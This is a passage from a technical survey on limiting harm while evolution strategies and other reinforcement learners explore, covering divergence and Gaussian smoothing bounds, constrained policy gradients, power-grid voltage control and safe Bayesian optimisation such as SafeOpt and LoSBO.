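where L_μ describes how a step under a fixed policy spreads states apart, and L_π′ describes the effect of changing the policy on the next state. In the feedback loop, L_μ = 0.5 and L_π′ = 1, so even at γ = 0.99 the visited states shift by at most 1.96 times the action change. This nearly matches the factor of 2 from the step-by-step calculation. The proof requires γL_μ < 1, but the work describes this as stricter than necessary and offers a more general stability condition in its place.

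### Why divergence bounds fail for deterministic policies

Many safe-learning methods measure a policy change by how much the old and new policies' action probabilities overlap. The usual measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all actions. If the old policy shows customers option A 90% of the time and option B 10% of the time, and the new policy shows them 80% and 20% of the time, the total variation is 0.1. The two policies could then make the same choice 90% of the time.

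Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this measure to limit expected cost, where the operator might charge a cost of 1 for every step in violation. For a parent π and a new policy π′, the increase in expected discounted cost is at most

1/(1 − γ) · average of [A_C + 2γε_C/(1 − γ) · D_TV].

A_C is the extra cost of choosing the new policy's action once and then returning to the parent. D_TV is the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in a state, and ε_C is the largest average extra cost in any state. The outer average covers only states that the parent visits, so the operator can estimate much of the formula from existing logs before running the new policy. This is an advantage over the step-by-step calculation, which needs limits for every state that the new policy might reach.

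The guarantee is weak for long tasks. The algorithm keeps the average KL divergence between successive policies below δ, but with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the new policy's expected cost can still exceed its limit by up to 1,400ε_C. If each violating step costs 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee is informative only when ε_C is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that updates with the full theoretical guarantee would be too small in practice, and their algorithm approximates these updates. Discounting also gives late violations little weight, since one at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one at the start.

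*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) gives a related bound that applies directly to the weights of softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability. A change in weights alters the distribution of visited states by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the length of the change. The bound requires no stability condition, because two trajectories stay identical as long as both policies choose the same actions. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 198, but two distributions can differ by at most 2 on this scale, so the bound is informative only for weight changes shorter than about 0.01.

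The offspring of an ES are usually deterministic, so each puts all its probability on one action per state. If the parent applies a force of −0.600 and the offspring −0.599, their action probabilities don't overlap and the total variation is 1, the same as if the offspring applied the maximum force in the opposite direction. Maran and colleagues give the general case, where a learner's actions are all arbitrarily close to the expert's and the total variation is still 1 in every state. The KL divergence is infinite, so an offspring whose actions differ from the parent's can't meet a limit such as δ.

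Achiam and colleagues' formula can still give a finite number, because ε_C may shrink as the actions get closer. But the divergence no longer adds information, and ε_C is a maximum over all states. An operator who could calculate that maximum would already know most of what the bound is supposed to provide.

### Restoring the overlap with a little action noise

Adding the same Gaussian noise to both policies' actions makes their action distributions overlap again. The total variation distance between them then depends on the size of the action difference relative to σ_a.

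| Difference between the two actions | No action noise | σ_a = 0.02 | σ_a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

For a single action, the same reasoning over a whole episode gives a limit on the harm rate. Let d be the root-mean-square difference between the two policies' intended actions, measured on the states that the noisy parent visits. If p and p′ are the harm rates of the noisy parent and the noisy offspring, then

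p′ ≤ p + d√T/(2σ_a).

This formula follows from summing the KL divergence over all steps and applying Pinsker's inequality, which Achiam and colleagues also use to convert KL divergence into total variation. The operator can apply it without a model of the machine or Lipschitz constants, and can measure d before the offspring runs. The formula justifies matching perturbations by their average change in action, but only if the perturbations are small and the action noise stays on.

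To add at most one percentage point to the harm rate over 500 steps, d must be below about σ_a/1,100, so almost all of the exploration would come from the action noise. That noise is itself a risk, causing harm in about 0.7% of runs over 500 steps in the feedback loop at σ_a = 0.2. Lowering σ_a reduces this risk but also lowers the limit on d by the same factor. Maran and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in imitation learning, where added noise gives stronger guarantees, but the learner is then compared with a noisy expert that may perform worse.

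### Measuring distance instead of overlap

The Wasserstein distance between two deterministic actions is the distance between the actions themselves, so −0.600 and −0.599 are 0.001 apart and no noise is needed. Maran and colleagues use this distance to prove that return falls by at most L_Q/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the two policies' actions. The average again covers only states that the original policy visits.

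For an ES, the difficulty is that L_Q describes the offspring. It bounds how much one changed action can affect all later rewards if the offspring stays in control. In the feedback loop with γ = 0.99 and a cost of |x|, one unit of action adds at most 2.4 units of later cost if ε = 0.1. If ε = 0.6, the later costs grow faster than the discount reduces them, and no finite L_Q exists. An unstable offspring therefore can't satisfy the bound merely because its actions look harmless near x = 0.

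The policies can also swap roles in the proof. The bound then uses the parent's L_Q but averages the action distance over the states the offspring visits, which the operator doesn't know in advance. Clipping the action difference solves this by keeping the distance at most Δ in every state, so the operator needs to analyse only the parent.

A count of violations jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The operator can replace it with a penalty that rises linearly from 0 at |x| = 0.8 to 1 at |x| = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. This penalty has a slope of at most 5 and is never lower than the violation count, so bounding it also bounds violations. Starting the rise further from the limit reduces the slope but penalizes offspring for states well within the limit.

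## Bounding the harm rate of a whole population of perturbations

A limit that holds for every offspring has to allow for the worst one. An operator who can accept a small harm rate only needs to know how often offspring drawn from the search distribution cause harm, and can measure this by counting the harmful ones.

### Counting harmless episodes

Suppose the operator runs n episodes, draws a new perturbation for each, and sees no violation. If the harm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper limit, which for small p is

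p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. A limit of 1% takes 300 harmless episodes, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one harmful episode and 6.3/n after two, so one harmful episode in 3,000 raises it from 0.1% to 0.16%.

The rule assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. Running 100 offspring 30 times each produces 3,000 episodes but only 100 independent draws. If 1% of the distribution is unstable, there is a 37% chance that the 100 include no unstable perturbations, and rerunning them does not change that. If perturbations come in pairs of opposite sign, counting each pair as one draw is the safe choice, and a limit of 0.1% then requires 6,000 episodes.

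An ES run breaks the assumption in another way, because the parent moves after every generation. With 100 offspring per generation, 3,000 episodes take 30 generations. Episodes from earlier generations are useful only if the operator can say how much the harm rate might have changed since.

### How far the harm rate can move with the parent

Let h(θ) be the probability that a policy with exactly the weights θ causes harm in an episode. h may jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring weight settings. The population's harm rate is the average of h over a Gaussian centred on the parent's weights. This average can't jump, because when the parent's weights change slightly, the new Gaussian still mostly overlaps the old one.

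Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove an exact limit on how fast such an average can change. Let Φ be the normal distribution function, so that Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. If the parent moves by δ, a vector of length ‖δ‖, and the harm rate was p, then the new harm rate is at most

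Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ_w).

In the proof's worst case, the harmful weight settings fill the region beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the parent's move, δ. No other arrangement with the same starting harm rate p gives a higher rate after the move. For p = 0.1%, the boundary is 3.09 standard deviations from the parent. Moving the parent half a σ_w straight towards the boundary reduces that distance to 2.59 and raises the share of offspring beyond it to 0.48%.

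| Distance the parent moves | Limit if p was 0.01% | Limit if p was 0.1% | Limit if p was 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ_w | 0.015% | 0.14% | 1.3% |
| 0.5σ_w | 0.064% | 0.48% | 3.4% |
| 1σ_w | 0.33% | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| 2σ_w | 4.3% | 14% | 37% |

The lower the harm rate, the larger the factor by which it can grow. A move of one σ_w can multiply a 1% harm rate by 9 and a 0.01% harm rate by 33.

The one-gain feedback loop shows that the bound can be exact. Offspring in this loop are unstable if the perturbation lowers the gain by more than 0.5, and with σ_w = 0.2 they make up 0.62% of the population. If an update weakens the parent's gain from 0.6 to 0.5, the stability limit is two standard deviations away and the true rate rises to 2.3%, matching the formula. If the update instead strengthens the gain to 0.7, the true rate falls to 0.13%, but the formula still gives 2.3% because it doesn't depend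 on the direction of the update.

Unlike the limits for a single perturbed policy, this limit needs no Lipschitz constants or model of the machine. It requires Gaussian perturbations with the same σ_w before and after the move, and the machine and starting states must not have changed. If each weight has its own σ_w, as the cart's should, the operator divides each weight's change by that weight's σ_w before computing the length.

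Salman and colleagues stated the lemma for image classifiers, where the noise is added to the image. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) states it for noise of any size, again added to the input. Neither work deals with exploration, so the version for an ES has to be derived from the lemma. The derivation is short because the lemma holds for any function with values between 0 and 1, including h.

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) has already used smoothing over weights to help owners recognise stolen networks. The owner trains the network to give peculiar answers to a secret set of images, and a suspect copy that gives the same answers is probably stolen. A thief may alter the weights to remove this watermark, so the owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the copy's weights many times and takes the median score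 on the secret images. If the thief has moved the weights by less than σ, that median can't be lower than the 16th percentile of the original network's noisy scores.

The same percentile rule applies to an offspring's closest approach to a limit. If the parent moves by one σ_w, the median closest approach in the new population is at least the 16th percentile in the old one.

Watermarking needs an extra step to add noise, because the network in use has none in its weights. An evolution strategy (ES) runs the noisy copies, so the bound applies to its trials, but not to the unperturbed parent.

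### The same bound for action noise

With action noise, each episode contains T separate draws, and a change to the parent shifts all of them. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) analyzes that case. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation to protect a policy against an attacker who tampers with its observations. The attacker may choose each shift after seeing everything so far, including the earlier noise, so the theory for a single noisy image no longer applies.

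Their result has the same form as before. Let B be the square root of the sum of the squared shifts over an episode. An event with probability p before the attack then has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ) after it. The proof treats the policy and its surroundings as a single system that receives one noisy signal per step, so it also holds when the noise is added to the actions and the "attacker" is an update that changes the policy's actions before the noise is added. This application of the result is also a derivation.

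The total shift grows with the square root of the episode length. Suppose the harm rate was 0.1% before the update, and the update changes the intended action by 0.1σ_a at every step.

| Steps | Total shift | Limit with action noise | Limit if the parent moves 0.1σ_w under weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32σ_a | 0.28% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 1σ_a | 1.8% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ_a | 53% | 0.14% |

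A shift of 0.1σ_a and one of 0.1σ_w need not come from the same update, so a fairer comparison applies both bounds to one update. Suppose an update weakens the gain in the earlier feedback loop from 0.6 to 0.5, with a limit at |x| = 1. Under action noise of 0.2, the intended action changes by about 0.125σ_a at a typical step, which adds up to about 4σ_a over 1,000 steps. The actual harm rate rises from about 1.5% to 6%, but the formula allows a rate as high as 96%. Under weight noise, the formula gave the true harm rate.

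Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which their bound is exact, so nobody can tighten it without assuming something about the machine. Because the bound depends on the horizon, their guarantees didn't scale with the length of a game, and for the main experiment on the video game Pong they stopped play after one point, typically about 100 steps. The method worked well in these short games, where the guaranteed score against any attack within the budget was higher than an unprotected player's score under one practical attack.

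For small shifts, the Gaussian formula gives a much tighter limit than the total variation formula in the previous section. Starting from the feedback loop's harm rate of 0.7% over 500 steps, the earlier formula allowed an action difference of only σ_a/1,100 before the limit rose by one percentage point, while the Gaussian formula allows σ_a/66. However, the Gaussian formula requires B to hold in every episode, whereas the earlier one needs only an average over the noisy parent's states. Clipping the action difference at every step would meet this stricter requirement.

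Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, explain why the horizon matters for one kind of noise and drops out for the other. They want to reuse old episodes to judge a new policy, so they weight each episode by how much more likely the new policy makes it. With action noise, this weight is a product of T ratios, one per step. With weight noise, it is

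ν_new(θ)·P(episode | θ) / [ν_old(θ)·P(episode | θ)] = ν_new(θ)/ν_old(θ),

where ν is the density of the search distribution. Once the weights are fixed, the episode unfolds in the same way whichever distribution they came from, so everything about the episode cancels.

Metelli and colleagues measure the loss with a divergence d_2, which equals 1 for identical distributions. N old episodes are worth about N/d_2 new ones. If the parent moves by one σ_w, d_2 is 2.7, so 100 old episodes are worth 37 new ones. With action noise and a shift of 0.1σ_a per step, d_2 is 1.01 for one step but about 22,000 for 1,000 steps. At 1,000 steps, 100 old episodes are worth less than a hundredth of a new one.

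Reweighting is useful for estimating average reward but poor for estimating rare harm. If none of the old episodes was harmful, the reweighted harm rate is zero for every new parent, however far away. The confidence margin that Metelli and colleagues add is wide because it uses only the variance. For 3,000 harmless episodes and a parent that hasn't moved, it gives a 95% upper limit on the harm rate of about 8%, compared with 0.1% from simple counting. For rare harm, the operator should count harmful episodes first and then apply the Gaussian shift bound.

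### The number of weights takes the place of the horizon

The weight bound contains no T, but the distance that the parent moves depends on the number of weights d. In the version of ES that uses standardised scores, each update averages N perturbations. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* gives the expected squared length of such an update, which for large d is close to

α²·(d/N + m²).

Here α is the step size, in the same units as the weights. The value m, between 0 and 1, describes how consistently the scores favour one direction. The term d/N is the leftover randomness that makes the parent drift.

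With 100 weights, 100 offspring and α = 0.2σ_w, the update moves the parent by at most about 0.28σ_w, and a harm rate of 0.1% can rise to 0.25%. The table compares this policy with others, all with m = 1. The last row uses the published settings of the language-model experiment.

| Policy | Offspring | Step size | Parent moves by | Limit if p was 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 4 weights | 100 | 0.2σ_w | 0.20σ_w | 0.20% |
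| 100 weights | 100 | 0.2σ_w | 0.28σ_w | 0.25% |
| Network for the robot neck, 76,000 weights | 100 | 0.2σ_w | 5.5σ_w | 99% |
| Language model, 7 billion weights | 30 | 0.5σ_w | 7,600σ_w | 100% |

The bound is uninformative for the last two rows, since no population can have a harm rate above 100%. To keep the neck's parent within half a σ_w per update, the operator would need about 14,500 offspring or a step 11 times smaller. For the language model, the step would have to be about 15,000 times smaller.

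The harm rate doesn't necessarily rise when the bound is empty. The language model kept improving because nearly all of its movement was irrelevant to the score, but the bound has to cover the case where all the movement is toward harm. If harm depended on only 100 of the 7 billion directions, only the movement in those 100 would count, about one σ_w per update, and the bound on the harm rate would rise to about 2%. Nobody knows which directions those are, and they may not line up with individual weights. An operator can get the same benefit by letting the ES perturb only a small set of parameters.

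Metelli and colleagues met the same difficulty and compared it to the effect of the horizon on action noise. In their simulated tasks, the weight-noise learner generally did better than the action-noise learner when the policy was linear. With networks that had hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units, the divergence became so sensitive to small changes that the weight-noise learner could take only tiny steps, even though the researchers loosened the calculation and split the weights into separate groups. With these networks, the weight-noise learner scored lower than the action-noise learner in all four tasks, for example 77 against 89 for a simulated swimmer.

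Relying on old counts after changing σ_w is also risky in a large network, because almost all Gaussian perturbations have nearly the same length. The relative spread in length is 1/√(2d), or about 0.26% for 76,000 weights. Changing σ_w by 1% moves the typical length by nearly four of these spreads, so the new offspring come from a thin shell that the old ones rarely reached. In most systems the harm rate probably changes little over such a small step, but the earlier count doesn't guarantee this. The adaptive rule of Plappert and colleagues changes σ_w by 1% at every adjustment, so keeping this kind of guarantee would require the operator to restart the count each time.

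For small controllers, the bound lets the operator use episodes from earlier generations. In one example, the 100-weight policy has gone through 30 generations of 100 offspring without any harm. Given the distance to each earlier parent, the operator calculates how high the next generation's harm rate would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5% chance. That rate is between about 0.7% and 2.7%, depending on how straight a path the parent has taken. The same 3,000 episodes would have given 0.1% if the parent had never moved, and the last generation alone would give about 5%.

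It may be better to run all 3,000 episodes around one parent, then use them for a single large update. If none of them causes harm, the limit is 0.1% at that parent. Because N is so large, the leftover randomness almost disappears, and the operator can take a step of 0.5σ_w, which raises the limit to about 0.5%. The next 3,000 episodes then train the policy and, if they are also harmless, bring the limit back down. At a true harm rate of 0.1%, however, each round would contain three harmful episodes on average, so the scheme suits machines that can survive a few failures, or a simulator that shows at least as many failures as the real machine.

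### Putting the limit into the learning rule

The shift bound limits how fast things can get worse, but it doesn't push the population away from danger. Constrained learning does that by making the limit part of the problem. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set this up so that it works for either kind of noise. The learner minimises a main cost J_0, which is the negative of the reward, while keeping each further cost J_i below a limit b_i. It works with the combined objective

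J_0 + Σ λ_i·(J_i − b_i) − (ω/2)·Σ λ_i².

The multiplier λ_i weights the penalty for exceeding limit i. The learner alternates between changing the policy to lower the objective under the current multipliers and updating the multipliers. In the update, it raises the multiplier for every limit that the policy exceeds and lowers the others, never below zero. The last term, with a small constant ω, keeps the multipliers from oscillating.

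Of the two versions, C-PGAE averages the costs over a policy with noisy actions, while C-PGPE averages them over the search distribution, as an ES requires.

The proof guarantees that the final policy approaches the best policy that respects the limits. Many earlier proofs covered only an average over all the policies in the run, which is of little use to someone who has to deploy a single policy. The new proof also covers several limits at once and continuous states and actions. It mainly assumes that the slope of the objective is large wherever the policy falls short of optimal by more than a fixed allowance. This assumption rules out bad policies where the learner could get stuck, but it is hard to verify for a neural network.

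Because of the smoothing term, the solution exceeds any limit that takes a positive Lagrange multiplier to enforce. For a given policy, the best multiplier is (J_i − b_i)/ω if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is positive only while the policy exceeds the limit b_i. If holding the policy back takes a multiplier of 2 and ω is 0.01, the solution lies 0.02 above the limit. An operator should therefore set b_i lower by at least that much.

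A limit on average cost also doesn't determine how harm is spread across the population. Suppose each violating step adds 1 to the cost, episodes have 500 steps, and the limit is an average cost of 5. A population meets this limit if every offspring has five violating steps, or if 1% of offspring spend the whole episode in violation and the rest never violate. Limiting the average to 0.001 violating steps per episode would keep the harm rate to at most 0.1%, but a learner would need thousands of episodes to estimate an average that small.

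Montenegro and colleagues acknowledge that expected cost may be an unreliable guide to safe behaviour, and they extend both versions to risk measures. One is the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share of episodes. For the worst 5%, it is 5 in the first population and 100 in the second, so only the first would meet a limit of 10.

In their 2025 extension, Montenegro and colleagues switch the noise off after training and deploy the policy at the centre of the noise distribution, because many applications need a policy that behaves the same way every time. Under their noise models and further assumptions, the learner approaches the best deterministic policy. With weight noise, the deployed policy is the ES parent, which still needs its own test.

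None of this limits harm while the policy is still learning. The guarantees describe only the end result of training, and the penalty coefficient on a constraint rises only after the learner has measured a violation. Suppose the harm rate is 1%, the limit is 0.1%, and the coefficient has to reach 50 before safety outweighs speed. If the learner adds 100 times the excess to the coefficient after each generation, the coefficient rises by 0.9 per generation and takes 56 generations to reach 50. With 100 offspring per generation, about 56 episodes cause harm in that time. A high starting coefficient would help, though the first generation would still come from the original search distribution. Mestres and colleagues' guarantee covers training, but only from a safe start and with action noise.

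### Constrained random search for a power grid

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a method very close to an ES. After a short circuit, the voltage in a power grid drops and may not recover by itself. Operators can help it recover by disconnecting some customers, but aim to disconnect as few as possible. The paper uses a standard that requires every voltage to be back at 80% of its nominal value within 0.33 seconds after the fault clears, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds.

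The policy is a neural network that reads four voltages and the remaining load at three substations. At each step it can disconnect up to 20% of the original load at each of those substations. The learner, augmented random search, applies perturbations to all the network's weights in pairs of opposite sign, tries each perturbed policy on several faults, and moves the parent along the directions with the best results. Training used a simulated grid with 39 substations and 10 generators, and nine scenarios that combined three fault locations with three fault durations. One duration was zero, so three of the scenarios had no fault.

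The constrained version adds λ times a safety margin to the reward. The margin is positive while all voltages are within their limits, and the formal constraint requires its average to be nonnegative. After each round of trials, λ doubles if any trial violated the limits and halves otherwise.

This rule reacts quickly, since ten bad rounds in a row multiply λ by 1,024, but ten clean rounds undo that. λ can settle only if about half of all rounds contain a violation. With 100 episodes per round, that is a harm rate of about 0.7%. The harm rate can fall below this if the reward alone keeps the policy safe, or as the perturbations shrink during training, but the doubling rule doesn't push it to zero. An operator who wants fewer violations could let λ fall more slowly than it rises.

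In the reported tests, the constrained policy did better than the one trained by ordinary random search. After a 0.15-second fault at one of the training locations, three of the four monitored voltages failed to reach 90% in time under the ordinary policy, and two also missed the 95% target. Under the constrained policy, all four recovered as required. It also passed a test with a fault at a location not used in training. These are single examples of finished policies, and Vu and colleagues don't report how many trials violated the limits during training. Such violations hardly matter in a simulator, but without that count an operator can't predict from this experiment what training on a live grid would do.

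They also try a second version that subtracts a barrier term from the reward. For each voltage V, the term is 1/(V − limit)², so it grows without bound as the voltage approaches the limit. They argue that because the search always moves towards higher rewards, the reward can't fall to minus infinity, so the voltages will almost surely never cross the limits, even during the search.

That argument doesn't hold for the perturbed policies. Like any penalty in the score, the barrier term takes effect only after a violation. The barrier is finite on both sides of the limit, and a voltage can cross without passing through the infinite part because the limit moves. At 0.33 seconds the limit jumps from 0.7 to 0.8. A voltage of 0.75 is then 0.05 below the new limit instead of 0.05 above the old one, and the barrier term is 400 in both cases. Beyond the limit, the term shrinks as the voltage falls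 further, so only the other parts of the reward discourage a deeper violation. The term doesn't make the trials safe, though it may well be a useful training signal, since the barrier policy recovered all the voltages in the same tests as the constrained one.

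## Trying only perturbations predicted to be safe

Counting harmless episodes uses only whether each trial caused harm, but the log usually contains more, such as how close the cart came to the end of the track. A policy with slightly different weights will probably come about equally close, so an operator can use past trials to predict which weights are safe and run only those.

This method suits weight perturbations because each trial tests a single set of weights and can be repeated. Under action noise, how close an episode comes to being unsafe also depends on the random draws, so it predicts the next episode less well.

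All the methods below need a safety score g(θ) for each set of weights θ. The score is positive if the machine stays within its limits and zero if it just reaches one. For a robot near an obstacle, the score could be the smallest distance between them during an episode, minus the distance the operator wants to keep.

### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt, introduced in 2015, originally counted a trial as safe if its performance stayed above a minimum. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to safety scores that are separate from performance.

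1. The operator supplies at least one set of weights known to be safe, even if it performs badly.
2. The machine runs one episode with these weights, and the software records the performance and every safety score.
3. The software fits a Gaussian process to all trials so far. This statistical model gives a predicted score and a standard deviation for every candidate set of weights. The standard deviation is small near weights that have been tried and large far from them.
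4. For each candidate, the software computes a lower confidence limit, which is the predicted score minus β standard deviations. A candidate counts as safe only if this limit is at least zero for every safety score.
5. Among the safe candidates, the software keeps those that might perform best and those that might enlarge the safe set. It runs the one with the most uncertain scores and returns to step 3.

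With a suitable β, the probability that no trial in the whole run violates a constraint is at least 1 − δ, where the operator chooses δ. The search also comes close to the best performance it can reach safely from the starting weights.

### One gain, three trials

The earlier feedback loop x′ = 1.1x + u, with the controller u = −kx, has a single weight k. The state is multiplied by 1.1 − k at every step, so a natural safety score is

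g(k) = 1 − |1.1 − k|.

The operator can measure it by comparing successive states in the log. The loop is stable for k between 0.1 and 2.1, but the operator knows only that k = 0.6 is safe.

Suppose the model predicts a score of 0 for every gain before any trials, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the model, the scores of two gains a distance D apart have a correlation of ρ = exp(−D²/2ℓ²). The length scale ℓ, here 0.5, controls how quickly the correlation falls with distance. We set β = 2 and ignore measurement error.

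The first trial, at k = 0.6, gives a score of 0.5. For any other gain, the model now predicts 0.5ρ with a standard deviation of 0.5√(1 − ρ²), so the lower confidence limit is

0.5ρ − √(1 − ρ²).

This is zero at ρ = 0.894, which corresponds to a distance of 0.24, so the operator may lower k to 0.36. If each later trial uses the lowest gain allowed, the search proceeds like this.

| Trial | Gain | Measured score | Lowest gain allowed afterwards |
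|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

After three safe trials, the allowed range almost reaches the true stability limit of 0.1. An ES with σ_w = 0.2 would have drawn an unstable gain 0.6% of the time, without learning where the limit was.

The result depends heavily on ℓ. With ℓ = 2, the model assumes that the score changes slowly, and after the first trial alone it would predict that gains down to −0.34 are safe, even though the state grows by 44% per step at that gain. The most uncertain candidates usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so SafeOpt tends to run the candidates for which an error in the model matters most.

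### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small drone with four rotors, while overhead cameras tracked its position. In the first experiment, they tuned two gains of a linear controller. In each five-second flight, the drone had to move one metre. The search range deliberately included gains certain to cause a crash, and the only safety rule was that a controller must not perform significantly worse than the first one.

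SafeOpt ran 30 flights and never used gains below the safety threshold. The first three flights used gains close to the starting ones, and later flights spread out across the safe region. The final controller was fast and smooth, while the first was stable but performed poorly.

The second experiment used a nonlinear controller, again with two parameters. At first, performance was the only safety score, and SafeOpt moved towards more aggressive settings, which scored well but amplified measurement noise. The team stopped after a serious crash. They then added a second score that limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per second, and the search stopped expanding before it violated a constraint.

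They also tuned the controller for flying in a circle at 1 metre per second, then used the results to find safe settings at higher speeds, up to 1.8 metres per second. The model included speed as an extra input, so flights at one speed helped predict scores at another. The same technique could account for a changing battery level or load.

These are good results on real hardware, but they don't confirm the theoretical guarantee. The team set β to 2, which roughly limits the risk per flight, not over the whole series. A Gaussian value falls more than two standard deviations below its mean 2.3% of the time. If all 30 flights had been at the edge of the safe set, with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation would have been about 50%. Many flights were further inside the set, so the real risk was probably lower, but nobody calculated it.

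Two parameters are also very few. SafeOpt normally checks a finite grid of candidates. With 20 values per weight, two weights give 400 candidates, four give 160,000 and ten give about 10 trillion. Bottero, Luis and colleagues note in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that most current methods rely on such a grid and can't be extended directly to continuous weights.

Even without the grid, a function of many weights is hard to learn from few trials. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues report that this becomes exponentially harder as the number of weights grows. In one of their examples, a four-legged robot learned to walk in about 100 trials using ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes SafeOpt, with 15 well-chosen parameters.

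They also describe a way to search more parameters. A search in simulation first found about 15,000 good policies, each with 36 parameters, and placed them on a six-dimensional map. A damaged six-legged robot then searched only this map and learned to walk again in less than a dozen trials. Neither example had safety constraints, but using SafeOpt on such a map would involve fewer dimensions than using it on all the weights.

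### The constant that nobody knows

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that SafeOpt's guarantee doesn't hold in practice. Their first objection is that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the theorem's value of β with a rule-of-thumb value, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. In their simulations, such values led to significant errors in the confidence limits even under fairly easy conditions.

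Using the correct formula doesn't fully solve the problem. In the version that Berkenkamp and colleagues give, the required number of standard deviations is

β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ describes the measurement noise and γ limits how much the trials so far could have revealed about the scores. B is an upper limit on the norm of the true safety function. This norm is a single number that grows with the size of the function and with how sharply it bends, relative to what the model expects.

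An operator has no good way to find B. Fiedler and colleagues say that nobody can currently derive it from the kind of knowledge engineers have about a machine, and in their simulations a value that was too low caused significant safety violations. Trials give only a lower limit on the norm. In the one-gain example, the three trials show that the norm is at least 1.3, but they can't show that it is below 2. It is actually infinite, because the score has a corner at k = 1.1 and the model's correlation formula allows only perfectly smooth functions. The theorem therefore didn't cover the search, even though the search went well.

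The objection is a convincing criticism of the guarantee, but it doesn't show that SafeOpt often fails. The quadrotor experiments suggest that careful engineers can choose workable settings. Those settings still depend on the engineers' judgment, so an operator shouldn't present δ to a regulator as a proven failure probability. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, agree that reliable settings are crucial for avoiding violations and propose learning them from data instead of choosing them by hand.

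### Replacing the constant with a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). It still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe trial would be most useful, but not to decide what is safe. For that, the operator supplies a limit L on how quickly the safety score can change with the weights and a limit E on the measurement error. If a trial at θ gave the score y, then new weights θ′ are safe whenever

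y − E − L·‖θ′ − θ‖ ≥ 0.

The true score at θ is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance from θ, so the score at a perturbed point is at least y − E − L times that distance. This bound is certain if E and L are both correct, and the operator can tune β for speed without affecting safety.

In the feedback loop, the correct limit is L = 1. If an operator uses L = 2 and E = 0.05, the first trial gives 0.5, which allows a move of 0.45/2 = 0.225, down to k = 0.375. Further trials take the search closer to k = 0.15, but never past it. Setting L too high therefore takes more trials and gives up some performance. An operator who sets L too low can destroy the machine. With L = 0.5, the operator is allowed to move by 0.9, down to k = −0.3, where the loop is unstable.

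*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that LoSBO stayed safe in simulations on artificial functions and performed better than the other SafeOpt-type algorithms. The simpler safety rule therefore need not slow learning down. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid and can handle a moderately large number of weights. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the rule to several constraints, each with its own L, but the method still needs a safe starting point.

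Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers are used to working with slope limits and can sometimes derive them from physics or a detailed simulator. Slope limits are an improvement over B, but for a neural network, a limit derived from the system's equations is often far too large to be useful.

The choice of safety score also affects L. Suppose the operator scores the feedback loop by 1 minus the largest |x| in a 50-step episode that starts at x = 0.1. Every gain between 0.1 and 2.1 then scores 0.9, because the state never exceeds its starting value. An operator who tries only gains in this range would estimate a slope of zero and predict that any gain is safe. But the score falls to zero at k = 0.053, where the slope is about 48. With L correctly set to 48, each trial allows the gain to move by only 0.019, so getting from k = 0.6 to k = 0.1 takes about 27 trials.

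The earlier score, based on how quickly the state shrinks, covers the same range in one trial if L is known exactly and there is no measurement error. A good safety score therefore starts to decrease steadily well before the machine is in danger. Distance from an obstacle often does this, but a record of whether the robot fell changes only after a fall.

### An evolution strategy with a safe region

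*CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) adds the slope limit to CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that also learns the shape of its Gaussian search distribution. If some weights matter much more than others, CMA-ES makes this distribution narrower for those weights and wider for the rest.

Their safe CMA-ES also needs safe starting points, and the experiments used ten. It places the first parent at the best of these points and shrinks the search distribution until about 90% of draws should fall inside the estimated safe region. Each generation then follows these steps.

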